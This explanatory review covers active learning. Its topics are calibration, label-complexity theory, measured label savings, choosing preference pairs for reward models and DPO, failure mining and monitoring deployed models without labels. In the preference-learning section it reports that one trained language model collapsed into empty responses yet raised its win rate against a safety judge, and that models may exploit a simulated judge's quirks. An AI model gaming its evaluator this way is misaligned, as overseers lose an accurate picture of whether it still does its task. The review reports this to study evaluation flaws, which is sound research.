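A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives photographs a 0.8 probability of showing a fox, about 80% of them do. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated.

Poor calibration doesn't always damage selection. If a network overstated every top probability in the same way, least confidence would still rank the photographs in the same order. The ranking gets worse when the network is far too confident about some examples and less so about others. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, demonstrated this by randomly distorting a classifier's confidence on each image of a handwritten digit. Least confidence then chose less useful images, and the resulting model was less accurate than one trained with their own method. Because the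 distortion was artificial, the experiment shows only that uneven overconfidence can harm selection.

One selection rule estimates the model's calibration error on each unlabelled image. The program finds labelled images that received similar probabilities and checks how often each possible label was correct. The gap between those frequencies and the model's probabilities is the estimated error. The program asks for labels where this error is largest and uses least confidence to break ties. As calibration improves and the errors become more uniform, least confidence decides more of the choices.

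On a dataset of clothing images, accuracy halfway through the labelling was 75.6% with random selection, 76.0% with least confidence and 78.7% with the new rule. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the new rule's final accuracy of 67.0% only equalled that of BADGE. Its calibration was better, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still about 26 percentage points.

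Another weakness is that the method relies most on estimated calibration error in the early rounds, when there are few labelled images from which to estimate it. As an alternative, Bui and colleagues reserved 20% of the labels to correct the model's confidence after training, but accuracy fell significantly because the model had fewer examples to learn from.

### Estimating a language model's uncertainty

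A wildlife classifier chooses from a fixed list, so its probabilities are easy to compare. Uncertainty is harder to measure in a language model, which can answer in any words. There are three common ways to measure it.

The most direct uses token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model assigns a probability to each one as it writes. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but this makes long answers look doubtful. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of fifty tokens has 0.005. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* handles this, in tasks that label each word of a sentence, by averaging the logarithms over the length $n$ and choosing the text with the lowest result:

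$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Averaging token probabilities can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. If 49 tokens in a fifty-token answer about a medicine each have a probability of 0.99 and the number giving the dose has 0.5, the average is about 0.98 per token, which makes the answer look very safe. Differences in wording can have the opposite effect and make an answer look less certain than it is. A model may divide its probability between "red fox" and "Vulpes vulpes", so each looks doubtful even though the meaning is not in doubt.

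A second approach is to have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and measure how often the answers agree. A person or another model first groups the answers by meaning. If the largest group has six of ten answers, the disagreement is 0.4. Grouping avoids the problem with wording, but the score still doesn't separate ignorance from noise. A model that can name many mammals will give many different answers when asked to name any mammal, and a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it all ten times. Unlike a committee, which compares different models, repeated sampling draws every answer from the same model.

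The third approach is to ask the model for its confidence, for example as a percentage. This works even when the developer can see only the model's text. But the percentage is also generated text, and it may not match how often the model is right. If the model gives "95%" for nearly every answer, the scores barely help a selection rule rank examples. Developers can check any of the three measures against labelled answers. If the model was right on 140 of the 200 answers to which it gave 90%, then a stated 90% corresponds to 70% accuracy on questions of that kind. The result may not hold for other kinds of question.

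*Pioneer Agent* and *CARE*, both from 2026, start from answers that a person or another model has judged, so they don't rely on the trained model's confidence. Bui and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so their results don't show how much selection for language models would improve with better calibration.

In another approach, a large language model chooses the examples for a smaller one. In *ActiveLLM* (2026), Bayer, Lutz and Reuter tried to solve the cold-start problem, which is that an uncertainty rule needs a reasonable classifier, and there isn't one until somebody has labelled some data. They gave GPT-4 and other large models a batch of unlabelled texts and asked them to pick the most useful ones for training. They used the chosen texts, usually 32, to train BERT, a much smaller language model, as a classifier. With so few examples, this worked better than the traditional selection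 rules they tested.

The large model seems to choose examples by applying a general idea of what makes a good training set. No formula explains its choices, and they don't depend on the small classifier's errors. This approach is most useful at the start, before the classifier has any informative failures. For repeated rounds, Bayer and colleagues could show the large model its earlier selections, but they left out the labels because the models generally ignored them.

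### How few labels might be enough

Label complexity is the number of labels a learner needs to reach a given error. The standard example is finding a boundary on a line from 0 to 1. Dasgupta, in *Recent advances in active learning*, estimates that random labelling needs about $1/\varepsilon$ labels, or 1,000 for an error of $\varepsilon = 0.001$. With 1,000 random points, neighbours are about 0.001 apart, so their labels locate the boundary to roughly that precision.

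An active learner can take the same 1,000 points without their labels and find the boundary by binary search, asking for the label of the middle point each time. Each label roughly halves the number of points still in doubt, so ten labels are enough to infer the other 990. The advantage grows as the target error shrinks. For an error of one in a million, random labelling needs about a million labels and binary search needs about 20. Researchers call this an exponential saving.

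Binary search alone isn't enough for most problems. Suppose the positive points lie in a short interval on a line, and everything else is negative. Binary search can find the two ends of the interval, but only once the learner has found a positive point. If the interval covers 1% of the line, finding one takes about 100 random labels.

The disagreement coefficient measures this difficulty. Start with the best classifier and collect all the classifiers that differ from it on at most a fraction $r$ of the data. Then find every input on which any two classifiers in this collection disagree. The coefficient $\theta$ compares the size of that region with $r$, and takes the largest ratio over all values of $r$:

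$$\theta=\sup_{r>0}\frac{\Pr(\text{two classifiers in the collection disagree on } x)}{r}$$

*Rates of Convergence in Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) works out both examples. For a single boundary, the nearby classifiers have boundaries up to $r$ to the left or right, so the region of disagreement has width $2r$ and $\theta$ is 2. For an interval of width $w$, $\theta$ is the larger of $1/w$ and 4. When $w$ is 0.01, $\theta$ is 100, because a tiny interval placed anywhere on the line differs from the true one on only slightly more than 1% of the data. Classifiers that are all nearly right can therefore still disagree about every point.

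A small coefficient $\theta$ means that the region still worth asking about shrinks quickly as the learner rules out bad classifiers. According to Dasgupta, without noise the learner needs on the order of $\theta d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, compared with $d/\varepsilon$ for random labelling. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and equals 1 for a single boundary.

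This theory offers little guidance for large neural networks because they are so flexible. For almost any new example, there are two networks that fit all the existing labels but disagree on the answer. Ash and colleagues point out that a learner that asks for a label whenever two such networks exist would ask about everything.

### Why noise removes most of the saving

Suppose one kind of photograph is very common, and its correct label is fox with a probability of either 0.501 or 0.499. A classifier that must answer has to find out which. After a million labels, the standard error of the observed frequency is 0.0005, half the distance between either probability and an even split. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) explain in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* that, in general, the learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Choosing examples carefully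 can't help, because every label has to be for this same kind of photograph.

The location of the noise matters more than the amount. Suppose each annotator independently has a 10% chance of mislabelling a point, and that chance is the same at every point. The learner can put each of its ten binary-search questions to nine annotators and take the majority answer. This takes 90 labels instead of 10, with less than a 1% chance that any majority is wrong. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy note that exponential savings survive such bounded noise, provided the best classifier belongs to the family the learner searches. If it doesn't, the savings can disappear even when every label is correct.

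The worst waste comes from repeatedly asking about items close to an even split. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, give a strategy that estimates how much the labels vary at each point and limits how many it requests at very noisy ones. Another solution is to let the classifier abstain. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy set the loss for an abstention at 0.49, slightly less than the average loss from a random guess. The classifier can then decline the near-even photograph without requesting a single label, and for a boundary on a line the number of labels needed returns to the order of $\ln^2(1/\varepsilon)$. This changes the task, since someone else now has to deal with the declined items. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, argues that people often want this, for example when a medical system passes an uncertain case to a doctor.

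If the classifier must always answer and the noise can fall anywhere, much less of the saving remains. Let $\nu$ be the error rate of the best available classifier, and let $\varepsilon$ now be the extra error that the learner may add to it. Dasgupta gives these sufficient numbers of labels, apart from constants:

$$\text{active: }\ \theta\left(d\ln^2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{d\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\qquad\qquad \text{random: }\ \frac{d}{\varepsilon}+\frac{d\nu}{\varepsilon^2}$$

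For a boundary on a line with $\nu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this comes to about 20,000 labels for the active learner and 101,000 for random labelling, so the hundredfold saving shrinks to fivefold. With a disagreement coefficient of 100, as for the short interval, the active bound would be larger than the random one.

For years it was unclear whether active learning could fail to help in such cases or whether the mathematical bounds were too loose. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) summarises earlier results as showing that, with arbitrary noise, active learning can't in general do much better than random labelling. Hanneke, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, has since proved that some saving is always possible. His algorithm removes the disagreement coefficient from the largest term in the bound, so the saving depends on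 the error rate of the best classifier. Ignoring constant factors, an active learner needs about a tenth as many labels as a passive one when that rate is 10%, and about a third as many when it is 30%.

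## How many labels the choice saves compared with random selection

In theory, choosing which examples to label can save anything from nearly all of the labels to almost none, so the gain in practice has to be measured by experiment. Researchers usually take a labeled dataset, hide the labels, and reveal only those for the examples a selection rule picks. They repeat this with randomly chosen examples and plot accuracy against the number of labels for both methods.

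The gap between the two curves can look small when measured in accuracy but large when measured in labels. Suppose random selection gives the wildlife model an accuracy of 80% with 5,000 labels and 82% with 10,000, and a selection rule reaches 81% with 5,000. The rule has gained one percentage point. If accuracy under random selection rises by two points with every doubling of the labels, random selection would need about 7,100 labels to reach 81%, so the rule has also saved about 30% of the labels.

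### A task where selection saved nothing

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight selection methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. With few exceptions, the methods did no better than random selection, and some did worse. They included least confidence, entropy, BALD and core-set, and were tested with five models on four datasets. The two largest pools held 400,000 and 900,000 questions. To check whether the thousands of possible answers were the problem, the researchers also built two small datasets, about sports and food, with only 20 answers each, and the finding held there too. It also held when anywhere from 5% to 50% of the data was labelled at the start.

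To find out why, they trained models on the whole pool and recorded the probability each model assigned to the correct answer on each pass through the data. For 25–30% of the examples, that probability started low and stayed low, so the models did not learn to produce the correct answer despite seeing it repeatedly.

Karamcheti and colleagues call these examples collective outliers, groups of examples that resemble each other but differ from the rest of the dataset. Some questions require reading text in the image, such as the first word on a black car. Some need outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a car's hood. Others ask what is on a shelf that holds several things.

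Every kind of selection rule chose these questions. The uncertainty rules chose them because the models stayed unsure about them, and core-set chose them because they were unlike the examples already labelled. Even BALD chose them, because different versions of the network kept disagreeing about the answers. No biologist could identify the pair of eyes in the dark, but a person can easily read the word on the car and give a good label. The model still has no way to use that label. Whether more data would remove uncertainty therefore depends on the model as well as on the question.

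To test this explanation, Karamcheti and colleagues removed the hardest examples from the pool and reran the experiments. With half the pool removed, active learning was two to three times as efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth helped least. This is good evidence about the cause, but the procedure can't be used to save labels, because finding these examples this way requires labels for the whole pool.

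The result also depends on what models could do at the time. Current models can read text in images, so questions that require this would no longer be outliers. The question about the crowded shelf still would be, and newer models presumably have other groups of examples they can't yet learn from.

### Small gains on balanced data, larger ones when the target is rare

Data augmentation and semi-supervised learning are alternatives to active learning for getting more out of a few labels. Data augmentation makes altered copies of labelled examples, for instance by rotating an image or blending two together. Semi-supervised learning also uses unlabelled data, for instance by first training a network to recognise when two altered images came from the same original.

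Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, compared all three approaches on three image datasets. They added 500 labels at a time, ran every experiment 20 times and averaged accuracy over the rounds. Active learning alone improved this average by only 1–4% over random selection. Augmentation and semi-supervised learning improved it by up to 60% with labelled images chosen at random. Part of that larger gain came from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, so it relied on labels that other people had paid for but that a team with a new project can use for free.

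Werner and colleagues then added active learning to the best combination of the other methods. Margin and BADGE still beat random selection by a small but statistically significant amount, but core-set did not reliably beat it. The rules that worked performed almost identically. Werner and colleagues recommend starting with the methods that need fewer resources and using active learning only for the last few percentage points.

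Their datasets were unfavourable to active learning in one respect, because the categories were about equally common and a random sample contained plenty of each. By contrast, most of a three-dimensional medical scan is background, and the organ or tumour fills a small part of it.

Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025), in *nnActive*, studied models that outline structures in scans. They tested five uncertainty-based rules for choosing which small blocks of a scan an annotator should label, on four datasets with three labelling budgets each. All five rules beat plain random selection, which often picked blocks containing nothing of interest.

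Lüth and colleagues suspected this comparison was too easy, so they built a better random baseline. It picked one-third of the blocks completely at random and centred the rest on a randomly chosen structure or its border. None of the five rules reliably beat this baseline, and only entropy won slightly more often than it lost.

The results varied a lot between datasets. In scans with 15 abdominal organs, the uncertainty rules kept choosing similar blocks and sometimes left the model unable to find small organs such as the adrenal glands. The improved baseline did better because it gave every organ a chance of being selected. In scans of kidney tumours, the same baseline selected too little background, so the model marked structures that weren't there, and the uncertainty rules did better. Across the datasets, the uncertainty rules tended to catch up with the baseline as the number of labels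 grew.

The improved baseline needs someone to find the structures first. Lüth and colleagues argue that this is realistic because outlining an organ takes much more work than finding roughly where it is. So a little human knowledge about where to look can replace most of the benefit of an uncertainty rule.

The most dramatic claim of a saving comes from Google, which worked on detecting unsafe advertisements. As joejoe1313 (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, summarises it, a language model first labels a large pool with few or no examples to guide it. Clustering then finds places where examples with positive and negative labels overlap, and experts label only those confusing examples. Google fine-tunes the model on the experts' labels and repeats the process, tracking how well model and experts agree with Cohen's kappa:

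$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model and the experts agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If nearly all advertisements are safe, a model can agree with the experts 95% of the time by calling everything safe. But if chance would also produce 95% agreement, $\kappa$ is zero.

Google reported needing up to 10,000 times less training data for the same or better performance. The comparison is with labelling a massive dataset, not with having experts label the same number of random examples. The loop changes both which examples are labelled and who labels them, so some of the saving may come from better labels. Selection plausibly still helped a great deal if unsafe advertisements are rare, as the categories were in Lewis and Gale's experiments.

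### Choosing which responses people compare

Developers also train language models on human preferences. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores each response and predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) traces the idea to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues.

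Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person will choose A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Here the learner chooses which pair of responses a person will compare. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a method developed at Google DeepMind. For every prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. The reward model contains an ensemble of 100 small networks that start from different random values and learn from the same choices. They share the large network that processes the text, so the whole ensemble adds well under 5% to the number of parameters. Each member $z$ predicts the probability $p_z$ that a person would prefer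 one response to the other, and the algorithm requests a choice on the pair where these predictions vary most:

$$(A^*,B^*)=\arg\max_{A,B}\ \operatorname{Var}_z\big[p_z(A\succ B)\big]$$

In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and nobody would learn much from a choice between them. The pair with the most variance is "positive" and "Neutral."

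Zhao and Jun argue that the size of the uncertainty isn't a good enough reason to ask. Suppose the estimated difference in score for one pair is 3, give or take 2. That is a wide range, but the first response is better everywhere in it. For another pair the estimate is 0.2, give or take 0.5. This range is narrower, but it doesn't settle which response is better. Their rule scores each pair by

$$\text{remaining uncertainty}=D-|\hat d|$$

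where $\hat d$ is the estimated difference and $D$ is the margin of error. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.3, so the learner requests a choice on the second.

They show how much this can matter with an artificial problem in which $d$ separate comparisons must each be decided and one is nearly a tie, with a true difference of $\varepsilon$. A rule that considers only the margin of error spreads its questions evenly and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ choices. Their rule needs on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and a difference of 0.1, the first rule needs 10,000 choices and theirs needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

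The variance rule of Asghari and colleagues already has some of this advantage, because it measures disagreement about the probability of a choice rather than about the scores. If the ensemble's estimates of the score difference run from 3 to 5, the probabilities run from 0.95 to 0.99, whereas estimates from −0.5 to 0.5 give probabilities from 0.38 to 0.62, so the near-tie gets a much higher variance.

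### A tenfold gain from two changes at once

Asghari and colleagues tested their method on a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched a standard one that used 200,000.

The standard offline method collected all the choices on responses from the initial language model, then trained a reward model, and then improved the language model. The new method worked online, updating both models after every 64 choices, so later choices were between responses from an improved model. It also used the ensemble to select the pairs. The tenfold gain comes from both changes together.

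A third method in the same experiment isolates the effect of selection fairly well. It also worked online and generated 16 responses per prompt, but it asked for a preference between two of them picked at random. It did much better than offline training, so part of the tenfold gain does not come from choosing examples. Selecting the pairs by variance improved the results further.

Online training also needed a fix, because earlier versions improved for a while and then got drastically worse. In each update, the algorithm makes a response more or less likely depending on how far its predicted chance of winning is above or below one-half. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive amount to this difference every time, which prevented the collapse.

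The choices in this experiment came from a simulator rather than from people. The simulator was a reward model built from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model than the one being trained, and it had been trained on real human feedback. Asghari and colleagues argue that because the simulator is so much larger, its preferences are complex enough for the results to carry over to people. But people disagree with one another, while the simulator has a single set of scores, and the randomness in its choices exactly follows the formula assumed by the reward model that learns from them. The simulator was also used to evaluate the final models, so a model could have scored better by learning its quirks.

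The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain at one million choices. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate, which is how often the simulator prefers the trained model's response to the initial model's:

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of choices, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted values. Setting the two curves equal shows that the gain grows in proportion to $n^{\,b_1/b_0-1}$, where $b_1$ is the value of $b$ for the new method and $b_0$ is the value for the offline one. For the gain to rise from ten at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, $b_1/b_0$ must be about 2.2. If it were 1.5, the gain at a million would be only about 70. The projection also assumes that the offline curve holds up to a billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 in the offline run.

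### No consistent gain in models of up to seven billion parameters

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The four models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and AI judges chose the preferred response in each pair.

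The active rule worked in two stages. It first kept the prompts for which the model's responses had the highest entropy. Among those, it picked the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, which is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This measures how much more likely the current model $\pi$ is than the initial model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to give response $y$ to prompt $x$, multiplied by a constant $\beta$.

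Active selection did not consistently beat random selection, and it was sometimes clearly worse. With GPT-5 as the judge, the largest model beat its initial version 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on actively selected ones. With GPT-5-mini judging the harmlessness of the smallest model, the figures were 85.1% and 66.4%. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

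Oh and colleagues also ran the models on seven standard benchmarks to check whether they kept their general abilities. In one experiment, a model's responses shrank until all 16 in a sample were empty, yet its win rate had risen above 70%. The judge was a reward model built for safety, and an empty response is harmless. A model can therefore get a high win rate from a simulated judge even though it has stopped working. Asghari and colleagues print coherent responses from their trained model, so it did not degrade that far, but they measured success only by a simulated win rate.

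Active selection seemed to prevent some of these collapses. In two harmlessness experiments with Gemma-2B, the models trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 and 12.4 percentage points on the benchmarks, while those trained on selected pairs lost almost nothing. But each average comes from only three runs. The first loss has a standard deviation of 15.9, about what would result if one run lost 28 points and the other two lost none. On general instructions, the effect was reversed for Llama-3.2-3B with one of the judges. It lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

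### Why the results on preferences disagree

A third study, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), helps explain the disagreement. It collected responses to each prompt from 30 language models. An ensemble predicted each response's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction. A selection rule then picked two responses, and an AI judge decided which was better. The study used the resulting pairs to train a language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

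| How the pair is chosen | Gain of the language model | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax: the most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two responses that are probably excellent | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS: one response that is probably good and one that is probably poor | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
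| DeltaQwen: always a large model's response over a tiny model's, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The gains are increases in benchmark scores, which range from 0 to 1. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB, the two rules that look for a wide gap in quality, than with 60,000 random pairs. The older rules did worse than random selection. DPO makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, so it learns little from a pair of nearly equal responses, and the judge's verdict on such a pair may be mostly noise.

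DeltaQwen did slightly better still without using any labels, by treating responses from a model with 32 billion parameters as better than those from one with 0.6 billion. For DPO, most of the gain seems to come from the contrast between the responses, and learning which comparisons to request may add little. But DeltaQwen did much worse than random selection for reward models, and poorly with two other training methods. DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed among the best throughout.

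| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the trained model | 9 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion | 8 billion |
| Source of the responses | The model in training | The model in training | 30 other models |
| Use of the choices | Train a reward model that guides the language model | Train the language model directly | Train each kind of model separately |
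| Pairs selected | Most disagreement about the choice | Uncertain prompts, then the widest gap in implicit reward | Widest plausible gap in quality |
| Random baseline | Also online | Also online | Same pool of responses |

Part of the disagreement disappears when the effect of online training is separated from the effect of selection. Oh and colleagues used fresh responses from the current model in both of their methods. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold figure includes the benefit of such responses, so the two studies conflict only over whether selection adds to it.

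The benefit over random selection probably also depends on what the labels are used for. A reward model can apply what it learns from one informative comparison to many responses that nobody has compared, whereas in DPO each comparison directly affects only the two responses in the pair. The results for InfoMax, the closest of Melikidze and colleagues' rules to the variance rule, weakly support this explanation. InfoMax was far worse than random selection for DPO and 0.019 better for the reward model, a difference just inside the range they treat as noise.

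Oh and colleagues' rule was also meant to find wide gaps, and several differences may explain why it failed. It compared responses from one small model, which are probably similar in quality, and relied on that model's own implicit reward to find the gaps. Melikidze and colleagues had responses from very weak and very strong models. Oh and colleagues' rule also discarded whole prompts, while the other two methods chose a pair for every prompt. And because its entropy formula doesn't divide by length, it would tend to favour prompts with long answers.

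These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them by changing one element at a time. Oh and colleagues point out that they tried only one active rule. Zhao and Jun's advice to ask about near-ties also seems to conflict with the success of wide gaps. They aim for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and leave open how such a model affects the language model trained with it. In all three experiments, software made the choices instead of people, so how many labels selection would save with human annotators is still unknown.

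### What a fair comparison has to count

Counting labels alone makes active learning look cheaper than it is. Suppose random selection needs $N_r$ labels at a cost of $c$ each. Active selection needs $N_a$ labels, and each takes $h$ times as long because the examples are harder. If it also needs $K$ extra rounds of training at a cost of $g$ each, and setting it up costs $S$, it saves money only when

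$$N_r\,c > N_a\,h\,c + K g + S$$

In the wildlife example, the rule needed 5,000 labels, compared with 7,100 for random selection. If a label costs $1 and the chosen photographs take 25% longer to label, the total is $6,250 instead of $7,100. The $850 saved wouldn't pay for much of an engineer's time. If an expert charges $20 per label, the same calculation gives a saving of $17,000, which makes the loop much easier to justify.

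Chosen examples can take more work to label than random ones. In the medical scans, entropy was the best of the uncertainty rules overall, but it chose blocks full of structures to outline, while plain random selection often chose empty background that takes almost no work. Most studies count two blocks of the same size as the same amount of labelling. Lüth and colleagues instead measured progress relative to the amount of organ or tumour in the chosen blocks, and on that measure plain random selection did well and entropy did badly.

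How much the extra computation matters depends on what it is compared with. Werner and colleagues trained between 20 and 60 successive classifiers for each active learning run, whereas a team using random selection could label everything and train once. Oh and colleagues measured a 20-fold slowdown, which amounts to less than three extra minutes on one GPU per cycle. That probably costs less than having people compare a batch of responses, but it looks prohibitive next to an AI judge that answers almost immediately.

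Teams also need labels to test whether the loop is working, as they would with random selection, and detecting a small gain takes a large test set. With 500 held-out examples and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point gain would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes 6,400 test labels, more than the 5,000 used for training in the wildlife example.

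Tuning is even harder to justify. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) list the decisions a team has to make, including the selection rule, model, batch size and initial labelled set. They ran more than 4.6 million combinations and found that even the software implementation of a rule had a surprising influence on the results. This may explain why earlier comparisons contradict each other. Three surveys concluded that uncertainty rules work best, but each recommended a different one. In another study, random selection beat most rules in 89% of the experiments.

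A research group can try many settings because its labels already exist, but a team with a new task would have to pay for new labels to try each one. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox. The team therefore has to pick a rule in advance and trust that results from other datasets will carry over.

### What practitioners report

People who have used active learning are more positive about it than many of the experiments suggest. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language technology. Of the 120 who had used a computational method to deal with a shortage of labels, 63 had tried active learning. In a similar survey in 2009, only 20% of respondents had used it.

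Romberg and colleagues examined 33 projects since 2020 that had human annotators. Respondents considered 91% of the projects successful and thought active learning had been effective in 67%. Of the 33 respondents, 28 said without reservation that they would use it again. Most had used uncertainty sampling, the method from 1994, usually with a small language model such as BERT.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. To find enough experienced people, Romberg and colleagues emailed 601 people who had published papers on active learning. The respondents also gave their impressions, and a project that labels its data only once has no random baseline to compare with. Some of the successful projects might have gone just as well with randomly chosen examples.

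Among people who had never used active learning, 49% said they lacked the expertise, 37% expected setup to take too much work, and 32% didn't know of a suitable tool. Only 14% doubted that it works. Among those who had used it, the most common complaint was that the examples were hard to label, which is predictable because active learning sends annotators the cases that confuse the model. Waiting for the model to retrain between batches was a common complaint in 2009 but is now much less of a problem. More than half of the respondents would now accept waiting a full day.

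## How recurring kinds of failure are found and described

Selection rules based on uncertainty miss confident errors. If raccoon dogs moved into the forest, the wildlife model might label nearly all of them as badgers with a probability of 0.99, so the rule would rarely select their photographs for the biologist to check.

Developers find errors like these through failure mining, which means searching data or logs for examples that a given model gets wrong. They can't do much with a single error, such as one misidentified raccoon dog. The search is more useful if it leads to a slice, which is a group of examples that share a describable feature and on which the model does unusually badly. Developers can then collect more examples with that feature.

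### Paying people to find confident errors

*Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, distinguishes between "known unknowns", which are errors the model makes with low confidence, so there is some warning, and "unknown unknowns", which are errors it makes with high confidence.

Researchers have studied classifiers that help advertisers avoid web pages containing hate speech or adult content. Fewer than one web page in a thousand contains hate speech. Suppose the rate is one in a thousand, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Someone checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page the classifier had missed, and would come across about 1,000 harmless pages it had flagged.

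In 2011 they tried paying people to look for the missed pages. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, submitted pages that they thought the classifier would get wrong, and trusted judges checked them. The first version of the task paid one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error, but workers waited from a few minutes to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The second version showed the classifier's decision immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version split the two kinds of error into separate tasks and scaled the reward to the classifier's confidence, so that only an error made with very high confidence earned the full 50 cents.

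For comparison, people also checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of classifier confidence. The adult-content classifier was wrong on 16% of the pages and the hate-speech classifier on 9%. Among the pages that workers submitted in Beat the Machine, the error rates were more than 25% and 27%, respectively. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had rated an objectionable page as harmless with 100% confidence. In most of the random sample's errors, the classifier had come close to the right answer.

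These percentages don't count the time workers spent searching, so they don't show that Beat the Machine finds errors more cheaply.

The errors that workers found had patterns. A new model trained only on these cases could tell objectionable pages from harmless ones in held-out cases. It did poorly on the errors from the random sample, so the two methods seem to have found different weaknesses. Attenberg and colleagues left open how best to use such errors to improve the original classifier, and warned that adding too many extreme cases to the training data can do a lot of damage.

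A later method, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, gives workers more guidance. A program first learns simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions, and each worker starts from one of these rules.

### Detecting deterioration without labels

People can't check a model's work continuously, and sometimes the right answer isn't available yet. A hospital that predicts whether patients will die within 14 days has to wait two weeks to learn if it was right. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a warning system for this situation, called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M).

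Like query by committee, D3M looks for disagreement between models that should fit the training data about equally well. It compares the main model with many slightly different versions of it. These models are more likely to disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

The developer first trains the model with a final layer that produces a range of plausible scores, from which a program can sample as many alternative sets of predictions as it needs. The program then takes a batch of $m$ familiar inputs that were not in the training data, samples $K$ sets of predictions, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main model:

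$$\phi=\max_{k\le K}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq \bar y_i\big]$$

Here $\bar y_i$ is the main model's answer for input $i$, and $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is the answer in set $k$. Repeating this for many batches gives a range of normal values. Once the model is in use, the program computes $\phi$ for each new batch and raises an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the normal values. If nine in ten batches of ordinary wildlife photographs give a value below 12% and a batch from a new forest gives 30%, the program raises an alarm. The program needs no labels for the new photographs, but about one ordinary batch in ten will cause a false alarm.

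Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where they knew the model had got worse. With batches of 50, it raised an alarm 69% of the time for heart-disease records from other hospitals, 74% for a new collection of small colour photographs, and 99% for tissue slides from other hospitals. With batches of ten, the figures were 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart-disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50. An earlier method, Detectron, raised an alarm 82%, 83% and 96% of the time with batches of 50, but unlike D3M, it needs the original training data and more training for each check.

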